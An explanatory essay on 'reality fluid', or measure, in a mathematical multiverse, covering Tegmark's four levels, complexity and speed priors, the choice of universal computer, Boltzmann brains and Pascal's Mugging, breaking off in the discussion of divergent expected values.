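# Reality fluid: how a measure over a mathematical multiverse would weight the value of its parts

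## What is reality fluid, and why would anyone need it?

Reality fluid is an informal name for how much a world, or part of a world, exists or counts. Most writers on the subject call it measure, meaning an assignment of non-negative weights to worlds or their parts, normally with a finite total. The idea comes from decision theory and the philosophy of physics. It bears on what an agent should do if reality contains far more than the world people can see, perhaps even every world that mathematics can describe.

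Suppose a doctor can give a patient a drug that works nine times out of ten. Ordinarily, she would have an obvious reason to give it. Now suppose that every possible outcome happens somewhere. In some worlds a doctor exactly like her gives the drug and the patient recovers, in others the patient dies despite the drug, and in others the doctor withholds it and the patient recovers anyway. All of these outcomes occur whatever she does, so if all that matters is which outcomes occur, she has no reason to prefer one act to another.

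The usual answer is that the list isn't all that matters. Giving the drug doesn't add recovery to the list, but recovery may take up more of reality if doctors like this one give the drug than if they don't. We then have to define "take up more of reality", and we can't do that by counting when there are infinitely many cases. For example, infinitely many whole numbers end in zero and infinitely many don't, and we can pair off the two groups with nothing left over. The groups are therefore the same size by count, and it would take a measure to make the second nine times as large as the first.

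### Tegmark's four levels

The amount of reality a measure has to weight depends on which multiverse theory is right. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2007) sorts these theories into four levels of increasing variety.

Level I is more of the same space. If space is infinite and matter fills it evenly enough, every possible history happens in some region the size of our observable universe, under the same laws of physics. Tegmark crudely estimates that your nearest identical copy is about 10^(10^29) metres away.

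Level II comes from inflation, the theory that space stretched enormously in its early history. In many versions, the stretching always continues somewhere, and infinitely many separate bubbles form, each containing an infinite space. The fundamental equations are the same in every bubble, but the physical constants, the kinds of particle and even the number of dimensions can differ. String theory might allow about 10^500 variants.

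Level III is the many worlds of quantum mechanics. If the theory's equations always hold, a measurement with two possible results produces both, on separate branches. Tegmark thinks these branches add nothing qualitatively new to the first two levels.

Level IV is the collection of all mathematical structures, each a world with its own fundamental laws, so even the equations differ from world to world. The idea assumes that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same thing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, describes the physical world on this view as one more mathematical structure, alongside the dodecahedron.

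The main argument, in Tegmark's *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), starts from the premise that an external reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of that reality would have to make sense to aliens or a future supercomputer, so the description couldn't use human concepts such as "particle" or "observation", which Tegmark calls baggage. Removing the baggage leaves only abstract entities and the relations between them, which is how he defines a mathematical structure. His simplest example has two elements. They can be labelled 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, or "even" and "odd", with odd plus odd making even, and both versions describe the same structure. Tegmark also holds that two structures whose relations all match are a single structure. He concludes that a world that perfectly matches a mathematical structure is that structure, and calls this the mathematical universe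 hypothesis.

A critic can deny the premise, or say that the world has the structure but is also made of something. Tegmark replies that the extra something would have no observable effects. The argument also supports only the claim that our world is a mathematical structure, not the further claim that all the other structures exist. Tegmark's case for the others is mostly explanatory. If every set of equations has a world, nobody has to explain why these equations have one and others don't.

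Level IV need not contain everything a mathematician could write down, either. Tegmark himself hypothesises that only computable and decidable structures exist, partly because this would make it easier to find a measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who founded the discussion forum LessWrong, guesses in *Causal Universes* (2012) that a Level IV multiverse, if there is one, contains only causal universes, which can be computed forwards from causes to effects. For contrast, he imagines a small grid world in which the state of one cell depends on its own state a moment later. Some complete histories of the grid obey the rules and some don't, so the world has a logical description, but nobody could compute it forwards. Yudkowsky takes it as a hint that our universe is apparently causal when most mathematical objects are not.

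Level IV also makes the doctor's problem harder. A mathematical structure doesn't change; Tegmark compares it to a whole videotape rather than a single frame. So no one inside a structure can alter it. The structure contains both the doctor's decision and the results that depend on it. If her choice still matters, it does so by affecting which results come with doctors who reason as she does, and how much those results weigh.

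Even someone who rejects Level IV needs a measure. Level I contains every outcome, so cosmologists rely on weights there to test any model. Tegmark's example is the "open universe" model, which cosmologists rejected because the hot and cold spots in the microwave background looked too large for it. An infinite open universe would contain some regions with spots that large, so their occurrence somewhere couldn't refute the model. When cosmologists reject it at 99.9% confidence, they mean that fewer than one region in a thousand would show such spots. Because there are infinitely many regions, that fraction depends on a measure.

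### Two worlds, two acts

Suppose an agent has counterparts in two real worlds, the first with weight 0.9 and the second with weight 0.1, and can choose between two acts. Act A saves ten people only in the first world, and act B saves ten people only in the second. The acts tie without weights, but with them A scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent should do A.

Despite its low weight, B wins if it would save a hundred people, because it then scores 10. The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the ranking, since doubling both weights doubles every score. We can therefore set the total weight to 1 for convenience, as long as the original total is finite.

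Both worlds exist, so the 0.9 isn't the chance that the first one does, although it enters the arithmetic as a probability would. Some take the number for a fact about the worlds, while others take it for a statement of how much the agent cares about each. No agreed rule assigns such numbers to mathematical structures in general.

### Why the name sounds wrong

Yudkowsky was using the full phrase, "magical reality fluid", by December 2012, when it appeared in *Mixed Reference*, an essay about what makes sentences meaningful. He argues there that every meaningful statement comes down to reference to physical things and logic. For example, if one pile has two apples and another has three, the product of the two numbers is six. The apples and the rules of multiplication are enough to make that statement true, even though there are not six of anything on the table.

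Degrees of realness don't fit this scheme. The claim that one quantum branch is more real than another, or that making extra copies of a person makes that person's experiences more to be expected, seems to need a third ingredient besides physics and logic. Yudkowsky concludes that the reduction is unfinished rather than that such claims are nonsense, because he thinks they are needed to deal with Boltzmann brains. These are brains that random fluctuations will occasionally assemble in a large enough universe, some with your exact memories, before they dissolve into chaos. Most people would like to say that copies of you in orderly surroundings far outweigh such flukes, and that you can therefore expect the next second to resemble the last. Yudkowsky sees no way to say this without some notion of how much each copy counts.

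Yudkowsky needed this quantity but couldn't define it. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he explains that he uses "blatantly wrong terminology" for subjects where he feels confused, so that he won't mistake reasoning about his confusion for a solution. A respectable term like "ontological weight" would have made it easier to think that somebody had worked out the theory. "Fluid" isn't meant literally, but it does suggest that a fixed amount exists and that it can divide and flow. Those are substantive assumptions that need their own arguments.

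### The quantum precedent

The assumptions have a model in physics. Quantum theory assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible configuration of a system. Under the Born rule, the probability is the square of the amplitude's absolute value. If two outcomes have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. In the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen, and these probabilities are the weights of the two branches. Counting branches would give each outcome a probability of one half, which doesn't match how often the two results occur in experiments. If the heavier branch later splits evenly in two, each new branch has a weight of 0.32, and the total is still 1.

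The Born rule weights each branch by the square of its amplitude, which keeps the total weight constant when branches split. Suppose a branch with amplitude 1 splits into two equal branches, each with an amplitude of about 0.707. The squares are 0.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 1. With the fourth power they would be 0.25 and 0.25, and half the weight would disappear. Yudkowsky complains in *Mixed Reference* that if the Born rule were simply a basic law, it could as easily have used the power 1.99999. This overstates the freedom available, because the total would then grow by about three and a half parts in a million at every even split. Aaronson similarly says in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* that the rest of the theory already singles out the sum of squares before anybody asks about probability. This explains why a conserved weight should be the square, but it does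 less to explain why branches should have weights at all, which is the part that bothered Yudkowsky.

Conservation matters because copying a person increases the number of copies. In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a person who runs as a computer program and buys a ticket in a quantum lottery with billion-to-one odds. She arranges that if she wins, her computer will make a trillion copies of her, run them for ten seconds and then merge them back into one. If each copy counts in full, then during those ten seconds the winning branch has a trillion times a billionth of the weight, about a thousand times as much as the losing branch. She should apparently expect to see herself win just because she used some spare computing power, which most people find absurd.

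Quantum splitting doesn't allow this trick, because a trillion quantum branches would share the weight of the branch they came from, and merging them would only add their shares back together. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable but can't see how to write a similar rule for minds on ordinary processors, where the number of machines can go up or down. By 2013 he was speculating that the rest of the multiverse might, for some reason, work the way quantum branches do, an extrapolation from the one kind of splitting that physicists have measured.

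Even within physics, the precedent may not cover every case. In *The Born Rule Dies*, Don Page (2009) accepts that the rule works for a single laboratory whose observer can tell all the possible outcomes apart. But suppose inflation has made the universe so large that many distant places contain laboratories in exactly the same internal state. The observer then can't tell which laboratory she is in, and Page questions whether the Born rule still gives the right probabilities. If he is right, even a Level I universe needs an additional rule for weighting copies in different places.

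### Tools for the rest

An agent who maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by that outcome's probability given the act, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. For example, an act with a one-in-four chance of saving eight people, and otherwise saving nobody, has an expected value of two lives saved.

**Linear aggregation.** The same arithmetic can run over things that all exist. Call any piece of a world that can carry value a part: a person, say, or a moment of experience, or a causal node, meaning a single event in the network of causes and effects that makes up the world. The local value of a part is the value located in it, before any weighting. Linear aggregation then values the whole as

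V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where wᵢ is the weight of part i and vᵢ its local value. Three parts with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and local values 10, 0 and −5 give a whole worth 4. The two-world example above used this formula, with lives saved as the local values. It assumes that a part contributes the same amount whatever else exists, so that a second copy of a happy life adds as much, per unit of weight, as the first. One can accept a measure and still reject that assumption.

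**Program length and complexity weight.** Here, the complexity of a world is the length K in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. Its complexity weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. At 20 bits the weight is 1 in 1,048,576. Ordinary evidence can overcome even a prior probability (the probability one starts with, before any evidence) this low. Yudkowsky suggests flipping a coin twenty times and writing down the results, which leaves you believing in a sequence that had odds of about a million to one against it beforehand. An explanation that sounds simple can also require a long program. "Thor did it" is a shorter sentence than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but a program that simulates the mind of a god would be much longer than one that simulates the equations.

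**Up-arrow notation.** The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised a notation for numbers too large for ordinary exponents. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑5 is 3⁵, or 243. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), which is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the double arrow, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. A tower of four 3s equals a number with over three and a half trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, has 81 digits.

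The number 3↑↑↑3 is enormous, but a few lines of code can define it. A world with 3↑↑↑3 people can therefore have a fairly short program and a complexity weight that is far from negligible. Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger offers to save some such number of lives in exchange for five dollars, depends on this mismatch between a number's size and the length of the program that defines it.

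## Does a mathematical multiverse come with a measure?

The claim that every mathematical structure exists determines which worlds there are, but not how much each one counts. Tegmark once suggested weighting them all equally. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objects in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that this is impossible with infinitely many structures.

If the structures form an infinite list, they cannot all have the same weight and add up to 1. Suppose each has weight p. If p is more than zero, any collection of more than 1/p structures weighs more than 1, and if p is zero, the whole list has total weight zero.

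The second line assumes that the weight of an infinite collection is the sum of its members' weights. Without this assumption, every structure can weigh zero while the whole list weighs 1, but this has strange consequences. *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, includes a reader's puzzle in which you draw two whole numbers at random, with every number equally likely. Once you see the first number, you should be certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the first. But if you had looked at the second number first, you would have been just as certain that the first was larger.

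Unequal weights avoid the problem. The series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, so it could weight an endless list of worlds ranked from simplest to most complex. Many other series would do as well. Page (2006), in *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories*, describes a whole family of them, in which the nth world gets a weight of

(1/m) × (m/(m+1))ⁿ

for some whole number m. If m is 1, the simplest world gets half the total weight, and if m is 99, it gets one hundredth. The weights add up to 1 either way, and every world exists either way.

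### Proportions depend on the order

An agent can't replace weights with the proportion of worlds that have some feature, because among infinitely many worlds that proportion can depend on the order in which they are counted. *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) illustrates this with the whole numbers. Half of them are even if they are counted as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If they are sorted alphabetically, as a word processor would sort them, the list begins 1, 10, 100, 1000, and the proportion of even numbers approaches 100%.

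That second list never reaches 2, but a list without that flaw has the same problem. Taking two odd numbers for every even one gives 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on. Every whole number appears exactly once, and a third of them are even.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Alexander quotes, uses people to make the argument. In his example, each galaxy in an endless row has ten billion people who see the world as it is and one person who is deceived about everything. If the deceived people from the first 100 trillion galaxies move into the first galaxy, those from the next 100 trillion move into the second, and so on, every galaxy will have 100 trillion deceived people and only ten billion who are not deceived, although no one new has appeared and no one's beliefs have changed.

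Separate mathematical structures have no familiar order, as numbers do, or positions, as galaxies do, so Tegmark thinks we need weights to sample from them. He calls the measure problem severe at Levels II to IV, and "horrendous" at Level IV.

At Level II, some cosmologists have weighted universes by their volume. Tegmark objects that doubling an infinite volume leaves it infinite. He also compares two flat universes. One is finite and closes on itself, so a traveller who goes far enough returns to the start. The other is infinite and repeats the same pattern exactly in every direction. The two are mathematically equivalent, and nobody inside could tell which one they were in, yet weighting by volume would give the finite universe no weight relative to the infinite one.

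Tegmark argued in 2007 that the measure problem can hardly refute Level IV in particular, because nobody has solved it at Level II either. That is a fair reply to a critic who accepts Level II, but it doesn't provide a measure.

### Restricting reality to computable structures

In the same paper, Tegmark proposes to shrink the problem. His computable universe hypothesis is that computations that always finish can define all the relations in the structure we live in. For example, a program can check whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor, which always finishes. But a program that searches above a given number for two primes that differ by 2 might never finish. It stops if it finds a pair but searches forever if there are none left, and mathematicians don't know whether the pairs run out.

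Yudkowsky's causal universes have to be computable forwards in time. Tegmark asks only for a computable description, which could cover the whole history at once.

Restricting the multiverse to computable structures makes a measure easier to define. Each computable structure has a description that is a finite string of bits, and we can put all finite strings in a list. Even without the restriction, a measure with a finite total could give positive weight only to as many worlds as fit in a list. If the total is 1, at most ten worlds can each weigh a tenth or more, at most a hundred can each weigh a hundredth or more, and so on, so we could list every world with positive weight.

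But nearly every successful theory in physics breaks the rule, because it uses real numbers, most of which take infinitely many digits to specify. Tegmark replies that physicists have never measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, so the continuum may be an approximation to something discrete. He also admits that the hypothesis may look like a retreat from the idea that all structures are equally real, but he guesses that the structures it leaves out are undefined and don't exist in any meaningful sense.

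Even then, it isn't clear what to count. Two different programs can define the same structure, and it isn't clear whether that structure should count twice. No general method can always tell whether two programs define the same structure. Any two structures can also be combined into a third, with no relations between its halves. Tegmark notes that observers inside either half would see no difference, but that the combination might affect the measure. If the combined structure has its own weight, these observers may get weight from it as well as from their original structure.

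### Why the complexity weights have a finite total

Tegmark suggests giving a structure with an n-bit description a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This is essentially the complexity weight, but its total isn't automatically finite. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

The solution is to allow only prefix codes, sets of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. In an example from Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), 0, 10, 110 and 111 stand for A, B, C and D. The string 0111010110 can only be read as ADABC, and a reader can recognise each letter as soon as its last bit arrives.

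If the codewords of a prefix code have lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on, Kraft's inequality holds:

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1

In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, which is exactly 1.

It holds because each codeword can be read as the start of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The fractions that start with 10 run from a half to three quarters, so the codeword 10 covers a quarter of the line. A codeword of l bits covers a stretch of length 2⁻ˡ. Two stretches overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, which a prefix code doesn't allow. The stretches therefore fit side by side on a line of length 1, so their lengths add up to at most 1. On a computer whose programs form a prefix code, the shortest programs for different worlds are some of those codewords, so the complexity weights also add up to at most 1.

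This picture treats all infinite strings of bits alike, as Tegmark points out, but it gives a simple world more weight than a complex one because more of the strings begin with its description.

If that is the right measure, we should probably expect to live in one of the simplest structures that can contain observers. Our physical laws appear simple, which is some evidence for this measure. The evidence for its exact formula is weak, though, because any weighting that falls steeply enough with complexity would lead us to expect much the same thing.

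### Random programs and running time

The universal distribution adds up the contributions of all the programs that produce a world, not just the shortest. Suppose a world has one program of 10 bits and two of 12 bits. A computer fed random bits would produce it with probability 1/1024 + 1/4096 + 1/4096, which is one and a half times its complexity weight. The coding theorem shows that the two weightings never differ by more than a constant factor.

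Both assume that a world is something a program can print. They also ignore running time, so a program that takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps counts as much as one of the same length that takes a hundred. Nobody can calculate either weighting exactly in general, because no method can always determine what a program will eventually print.

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber starts instead from a very short program that generates and runs all possible programs, and so computes every computable universe. It alternates between them, because if it ran them one after another, it would get stuck on the first that never stopped. His fastest version, called FAST, works in phases. In phase i, a program of l bits gets 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before.

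Running every program gives each a share of the computing time, but the size of that share depends on the schedule. Under FAST, each extra bit of program length halves it. Another schedule could also reach every program eventually but divide the time differently, so neither "run everything" nor "everything exists" determines a measure.

Schmidhuber gets a measure by postulating that the total probability of everything FAST hasn't computed by time t should be inversely proportional to t. He calls the result the speed prior and gives a procedure for sampling from it, which starts with tossing a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the computer may run for up to 2ⁱ steps. Whenever it needs another bit of program, another toss supplies the bit and the time limit halves.

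This can reverse the ranking of two worlds. Suppose the first has a 20-bit program that needs 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and the second has a 30-bit program that needs only 2¹⁰ steps, or 1,024. If we count only these two programs, the first world weighs 1,024 times as much as the second under the universal distribution. If both programs read all their bits at the start, Schmidhuber's procedure runs the first to completion with probability 2⁻⁷⁹ and the second with probability 2⁻⁶⁹, so the second world weighs 1,024 times as much as the first.

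Under the speed prior, endless true randomness would take too much computing, so Schmidhuber expects a short, fast program to determine when each neutron decays. He acknowledges that most physicists disagree and that there is no evidence for such a program, but suggests that nobody has looked systematically. He also infers that our universe has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it already has, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute.

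His case for the postulate is that whoever or whatever computes our universe probably has limited resources. That makes sense if something does compute the worlds. In Tegmark's view, though, mathematical structures exist without anything running them, so there is no running time to count against them. Tegmark thinks a complete description of our universe, including all its quantum branches, would probably fit on a memory stick, and he finds it absurd that making the stick could affect whether those worlds exist.

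### Which computer?

All of these weights depend on the choice of a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate every other computer. The physicist Markus Müller gives the exact condition in *Law without law* (2017). For every computer T, there must be a fixed string x_T such that U, given x_T followed by any program p, produces what T would produce from p alone. This string acts as a translator, so if it is c bits long, no world's shortest program on U is more than c bits longer than its shortest program on T.

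If two computers U and V are both universal, each has a translator for the other. It follows that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on U, and c depends on the two computers but not on x. This is the invariance theorem.

Even a constant can have a very large effect when it is in an exponent. Suppose that worlds A and B both need 1,000 bits on U, so their weights are equal. On V, A still needs 1,000 bits but B needs 1,300, so A weighs 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, times as much as B. An agent who was indifferent between saving one person in A and one in B should now prefer saving the person in A to saving a billion billion people in B. Yet 300 bits is less than 40 characters of ordinary text. If c is 300, the theorem allows A's description to become 300 bits shorter while B's becomes 300 bits longer, which would change the ratio by a factor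 of about 10¹⁸⁰.

Alexander imagines a programming language in which the single bit 1 stands for the Harry Potter universe. That universe would then be the simplest thing in existence, and we should expect most observers to live there. Kraft's theorem doesn't rule this out, because any list of codeword lengths that satisfies its inequality belongs to some prefix code, and we can assign the codewords as we like.

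One response is to rely only on conclusions that hold for every universal computer. *Realism about the external world* (2026) defends this policy for a theory that uses algorithmic probability to predict observations. The policy is standard in algorithmic information theory, and it works well for long-run prediction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that switching computers changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant, which matters less as the data grow.

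It works less well for choosing between A and B. That choice depends on a single ratio of weights, and more data won't correct the ratio if both worlds exist. Leike finds a similar gap between prediction and action in AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses acts by their expected reward under a universal prior. He shows that a badly chosen computer can have drastic consequences for AIXI, and no invariance theorem protects its choices.

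It would help if some computers were more natural than others. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to average over all universal computers, giving little weight to the perverse ones. He asks how likely one computer, given random input, is to simulate another, hoping that perverse computers will be hard to simulate. Leike calls the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. We could instead require a computer to have a short translator on some reference machine, but then we would have to choose the reference machine.

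Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), show that choosing a universal computer amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is, but they don't claim this solves the problem. Tegmark sees no obvious candidate for the encoding. Others accept that the choice is arbitrary and treat it as part of what an agent cares about.

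### Can contradictory structures coexist?

Some critics think the mathematical multiverse has a problem even before anyone assigns weights to its parts. Page calls Level IV "logical nonsense". He argues that one mathematical structure could contain the statement that spacetime exists and another the statement that it doesn't, and that the two can't both describe reality. A defender might reply that each describes a separate world, but Page answers that all these worlds, together with the statements about each, would form one bigger structure, which alone would describe ultimate reality.

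Tegmark replies that structures don't assert anything. One can contain a spacetime and another lack one without contradiction, just as one house can have a cellar and another not. This seems right, since he defines structures as entities and relations rather than as sets of claims.

He also accepts part of Page's second point, since any finite number of structures can be unconnected pieces of a single larger one. But under the computable universe hypothesis, the whole of Level IV would need infinitely many defining relations, so it wouldn't itself be a computable structure. This also avoids the paradoxes of a collection that contains itself.

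Whichever of them is right, the parts of the multiverse still need weights. Page argues that if all the universes exist, we need an objective weight for each before we can predict what a typical observer sees. We would then have to ask why this measure holds, instead of why these equations do.

### Is a measure extra baggage?

Page's question is awkward for Tegmark, who won't allow some structures a special mark of existence that others lack. A structure contains neither such a mark nor a number for its own weight, so if the mark is baggage, a measure seems to be baggage too.

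Alexander replies that everyone who believes in infinitely many universes or observers needs a measure too. Suppose there are infinitely many worlds with about ten billion people each. Every world has a tallest person, so infinitely many people are the tallest in their world and infinitely many aren't. Someone who compares only the sizes of these two infinities might conclude that you have an even chance of being the tallest person in your world. The same would go for being the richest, the ugliest and so on. With ten such titles, your chance of holding none would be about one in a thousand, yet nearly everyone holds none. We need a measure to get the sensible answer of one in ten billion for each title.

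This is a good reply to Bentham's Bulldog, who complains that simplicity weights are an ad hoc addition to Tegmark's view but who also believes in infinitely many universes. It does not work against someone who believes in a single finite world. It also does not favour simplicity weights over any others that give the sensible answer.

Alexander adds that we already treat hypotheses this way. There are infinitely many explanations for the pen on his desk, and we put most of our probability on the simple ones. However, only one of those explanations is supposed to be true, whereas all of Tegmark's worlds are supposed to be real. Preferring simple hypotheses is a way of coping with not knowing which one is true, so it takes a further argument to show that simple worlds have more reality.

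### Would most observers be Boltzmann brains?

In a comment that Alexander reproduces, the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga objects that Level IV makes the wrong prediction about our experiences. Very few possible universes have the finely tuned constants that ordinary life seems to need, but Boltzmann brains would occasionally form in the rest. Climenhaga thinks the untuned universes are so numerous that their Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and that most of these brains have jumbled experiences. Our experiences are orderly, which he counts as evidence against the theory. He doubts that any principled weighting would avoid this conclusion.

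Alexander tries to estimate how many ordinary observers there are for each Boltzmann brain. He takes an unsourced estimate that a universe like ours produces one Boltzmann brain every 10⁵⁰⁰ years. Our universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, so its chance of having produced one by now is about 1 in 10⁴⁹⁰. He assumes that a universe with ordinary life has at least 10¹⁰ observers, so it would take 10⁵⁰⁰ universes of this age to produce as many Boltzmann brains. But he uses a fine-tuning estimate that one universe in 10²²⁹ allows life. On these figures, ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains by about 10²⁷¹ to 1.

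Alexander calls both estimates "extremely made up", and he mainly argues that Climenhaga would have to do a calculation like this to make the objection work. The calculation also applies our universe's rate of fluctuations to universes with very different physics.

It leaves out the distant future too. Stars burn out after a finite time, but the cold period afterwards may last forever. If it does, even a single universe would contain infinitely many Boltzmann brains and only finitely many ordinary people. Alexander regards this as a general paradox of infinity rather than a special problem for Tegmark. A complexity weight for the whole universe doesn't solve it, since the same program produces the early people and the late brains. Solving it would take a rule for dividing a universe's weight among its parts.

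Tegmark uses Boltzmann brains to rule out particular structures as the one we live in, such as a world that consists of every solution to the equations of a classical field theory. Almost all of these solutions are disordered, so almost all the observers in them would be short-lived brains. A structure that combines general relativity with inflation does better, because inflation makes a typical region smooth enough for galaxies to form. But Tegmark concedes that nobody has rigorously defined "typical" for the infinite volumes that inflation produces.

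## Why does adding up value fail when the numbers become enormous?

Even if we solved the measure problem and agreed on a weight for every world, an agent would still need a reason to multiply the value of each part by its weight and add up the results. The best-known reason for doing sums like this comes from the theory of choice under risk, and it doesn't cover a multiverse.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. One of these conditions, independence, makes the sum linear. It requires that if you prefer A to B, then for any C and any probability p above zero, you also prefer a lottery that gives you A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives you B with probability p and C otherwise.

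For example, suppose you prefer tea to coffee, and a coin toss will decide whether you get a hot drink or a glass of water. It makes sense to ask for tea. If you get water, your request made no difference, and if you get a hot drink, it's the one you prefer. The water can't affect how much you enjoy the tea, because you never get both.

The parts of a multiverse all exist together, unlike the alternative outcomes of a lottery. Linear aggregation therefore also needs separability, the assumption that what one part contributes doesn't depend on the others. Pain relief seems separable, since it does a patient in Lima as much good whether or not a patient in Oslo also gets some. But the value of a left shoe depends on having the right one, so an even chance of getting one or the other is worth very little, while owning both is worth a lot.

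An agent can accept independence and reject separability. For example, an agent's utility might be the square root of the number of happy people. The first hundred people would then add 10 units of utility and the next hundred only about 4, so what a person contributes depends on how many others there are. The agent can still consistently maximise expected utility. One commenter under *Pascal’s Muggle* has a preference of this kind about copies. If forced to kill one of two strangers, the commenter would toss a coin, but if one stranger turned out to be a duplicate of somebody else, the commenter would kill the duplicate.

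Separability between worlds has a decent case behind it. Worlds can't affect each other, and if a happy life is good for its own sake, it's hard to see why events in an unreachable universe should make it better or worse. But this is a moral argument, and it could be wrong even if von Neumann and Morgenstern were right about lotteries. If we also apply separability to the people within a world, the world's value grows in proportion to its population, which causes problems when the population is enormous.

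### Pascal's Mugging

Yudkowsky introduced the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, after discussing a variant with friends the previous year. He had no satisfactory answer, so he invited philosophers to find one. In his 2013 retelling, a poorly dressed stranger claims to be running our world and many others as computer simulations. He offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people from dying in exchange for five dollars. Even the much smaller number 3↑↑↑3 would be more than large enough to cause the problem.

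The stranger is almost certainly lying. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a world in which he is telling the truth, giving that world a complexity weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If he offered to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people, the expected gain would be 10⁻²⁰¹ lives, and you could keep your money. Any description longer than about 332 bits would bring the expected gain below one life, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

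If he offers to save 3↑↑4 people, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, multiplying by 10⁻³⁰¹ removes only about 300 of those digits. The story would have to be more than a googol bits long to cancel even a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. A googol is at least a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody thinks the stranger's claim would take that many bits to write down.

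The problem depends on the size of the number. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's journal version, the mugger offers a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness. Yudkowsky complains that this misses the point, because he is willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. Complexity weights fall exponentially with the length of the description, so a payoff can outweigh that fall only if it grows faster than exponentially with that length. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem arises for ordinary physical stakes, even very high ones, because the observable universe is too small.

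The chance that paying the stranger kills all those people could cancel the chance that it saves them, but only if the two were almost exactly equal. If the chance of saving them were larger by only 10⁻⁴⁰¹, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑4 would still be a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect the chances to match so closely. Even if they were exactly equal before the stranger spoke, his promise to save the people would probably make them unequal, because the promise is unlikely to be equally probable under both hypotheses.

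The problem remains in a Level IV multiverse, even though the stranger is probably lying. If every computable world exists, he is telling the truth in one of them, and that world has weight 10⁻³⁰¹. An agent who cares about every world in proportion to its weight multiplies that weight by the value at stake, and gets the same enormous product as an agent who believes only one world is real but is unsure which.

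The problem arises even without the stranger, because an agent that uses complexity weights has to consider such worlds whether or not anyone mentions them. Yudkowsky worries that worlds with weights of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, in which our slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people, would dominate every decision. Worlds with even smaller weights and 3↑↑5 people would then dominate those.

We can write the sum out. Let world n contain 3↑↑n people. Its program has a fixed part, which describes the physics and explains how to calculate double arrows, and a part that specifies n. A prefix code can specify n in about 2 log₂ n bits, so the weight of world n is at least roughly

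2⁻ᶜ / n²

where c is the length of the fixed part plus a small allowance. If each person has a value of 1, the world contributes at least

2⁻ᶜ × (3↑↑n) / n²

to the total. Leaving out the constant 2⁻ᶜ, the second world contributes 27/4, or 6.75, and the third contributes about 847 billion. The fourth contributes a number with trillions of digits. The constant may be tiny, but it is the same in every term, so the terms eventually pass any limit and the sum diverges.

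### Why normalisation doesn't help

The weights add up to at most 1, but the sum of the weighted values still diverges because the values have no upper limit. Yudkowsky compares this with prediction. To find the probability that the sun will rise, we could take the probability that each program gives and average them by weight. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so no program contributes more than its own weight, and the sum converges. Rescaling the weights to add up to exactly 1 wouldn't make the sum of values converge, because it would multiply every term by the same constant.

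A commenter under *Pascal’s Muggle* suggests that normalisation, the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, might solve the problem. If the probability of there being n people were at least 1/n for every n above some point, the probabilities would add up to infinity, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. The commenter concludes that for large enough populations, the probability must fall faster than 1/n.

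That would be correct if the probabilities fell smoothly, but they don't have to. Suppose the population is 3 with probability 1/2, 27 with probability 1/4, 3↑↑3 (about 7.6 trillion) with probability 1/8 and so on, with no chance of any population in between. These probabilities add up to 1, but the expected population is infinite.

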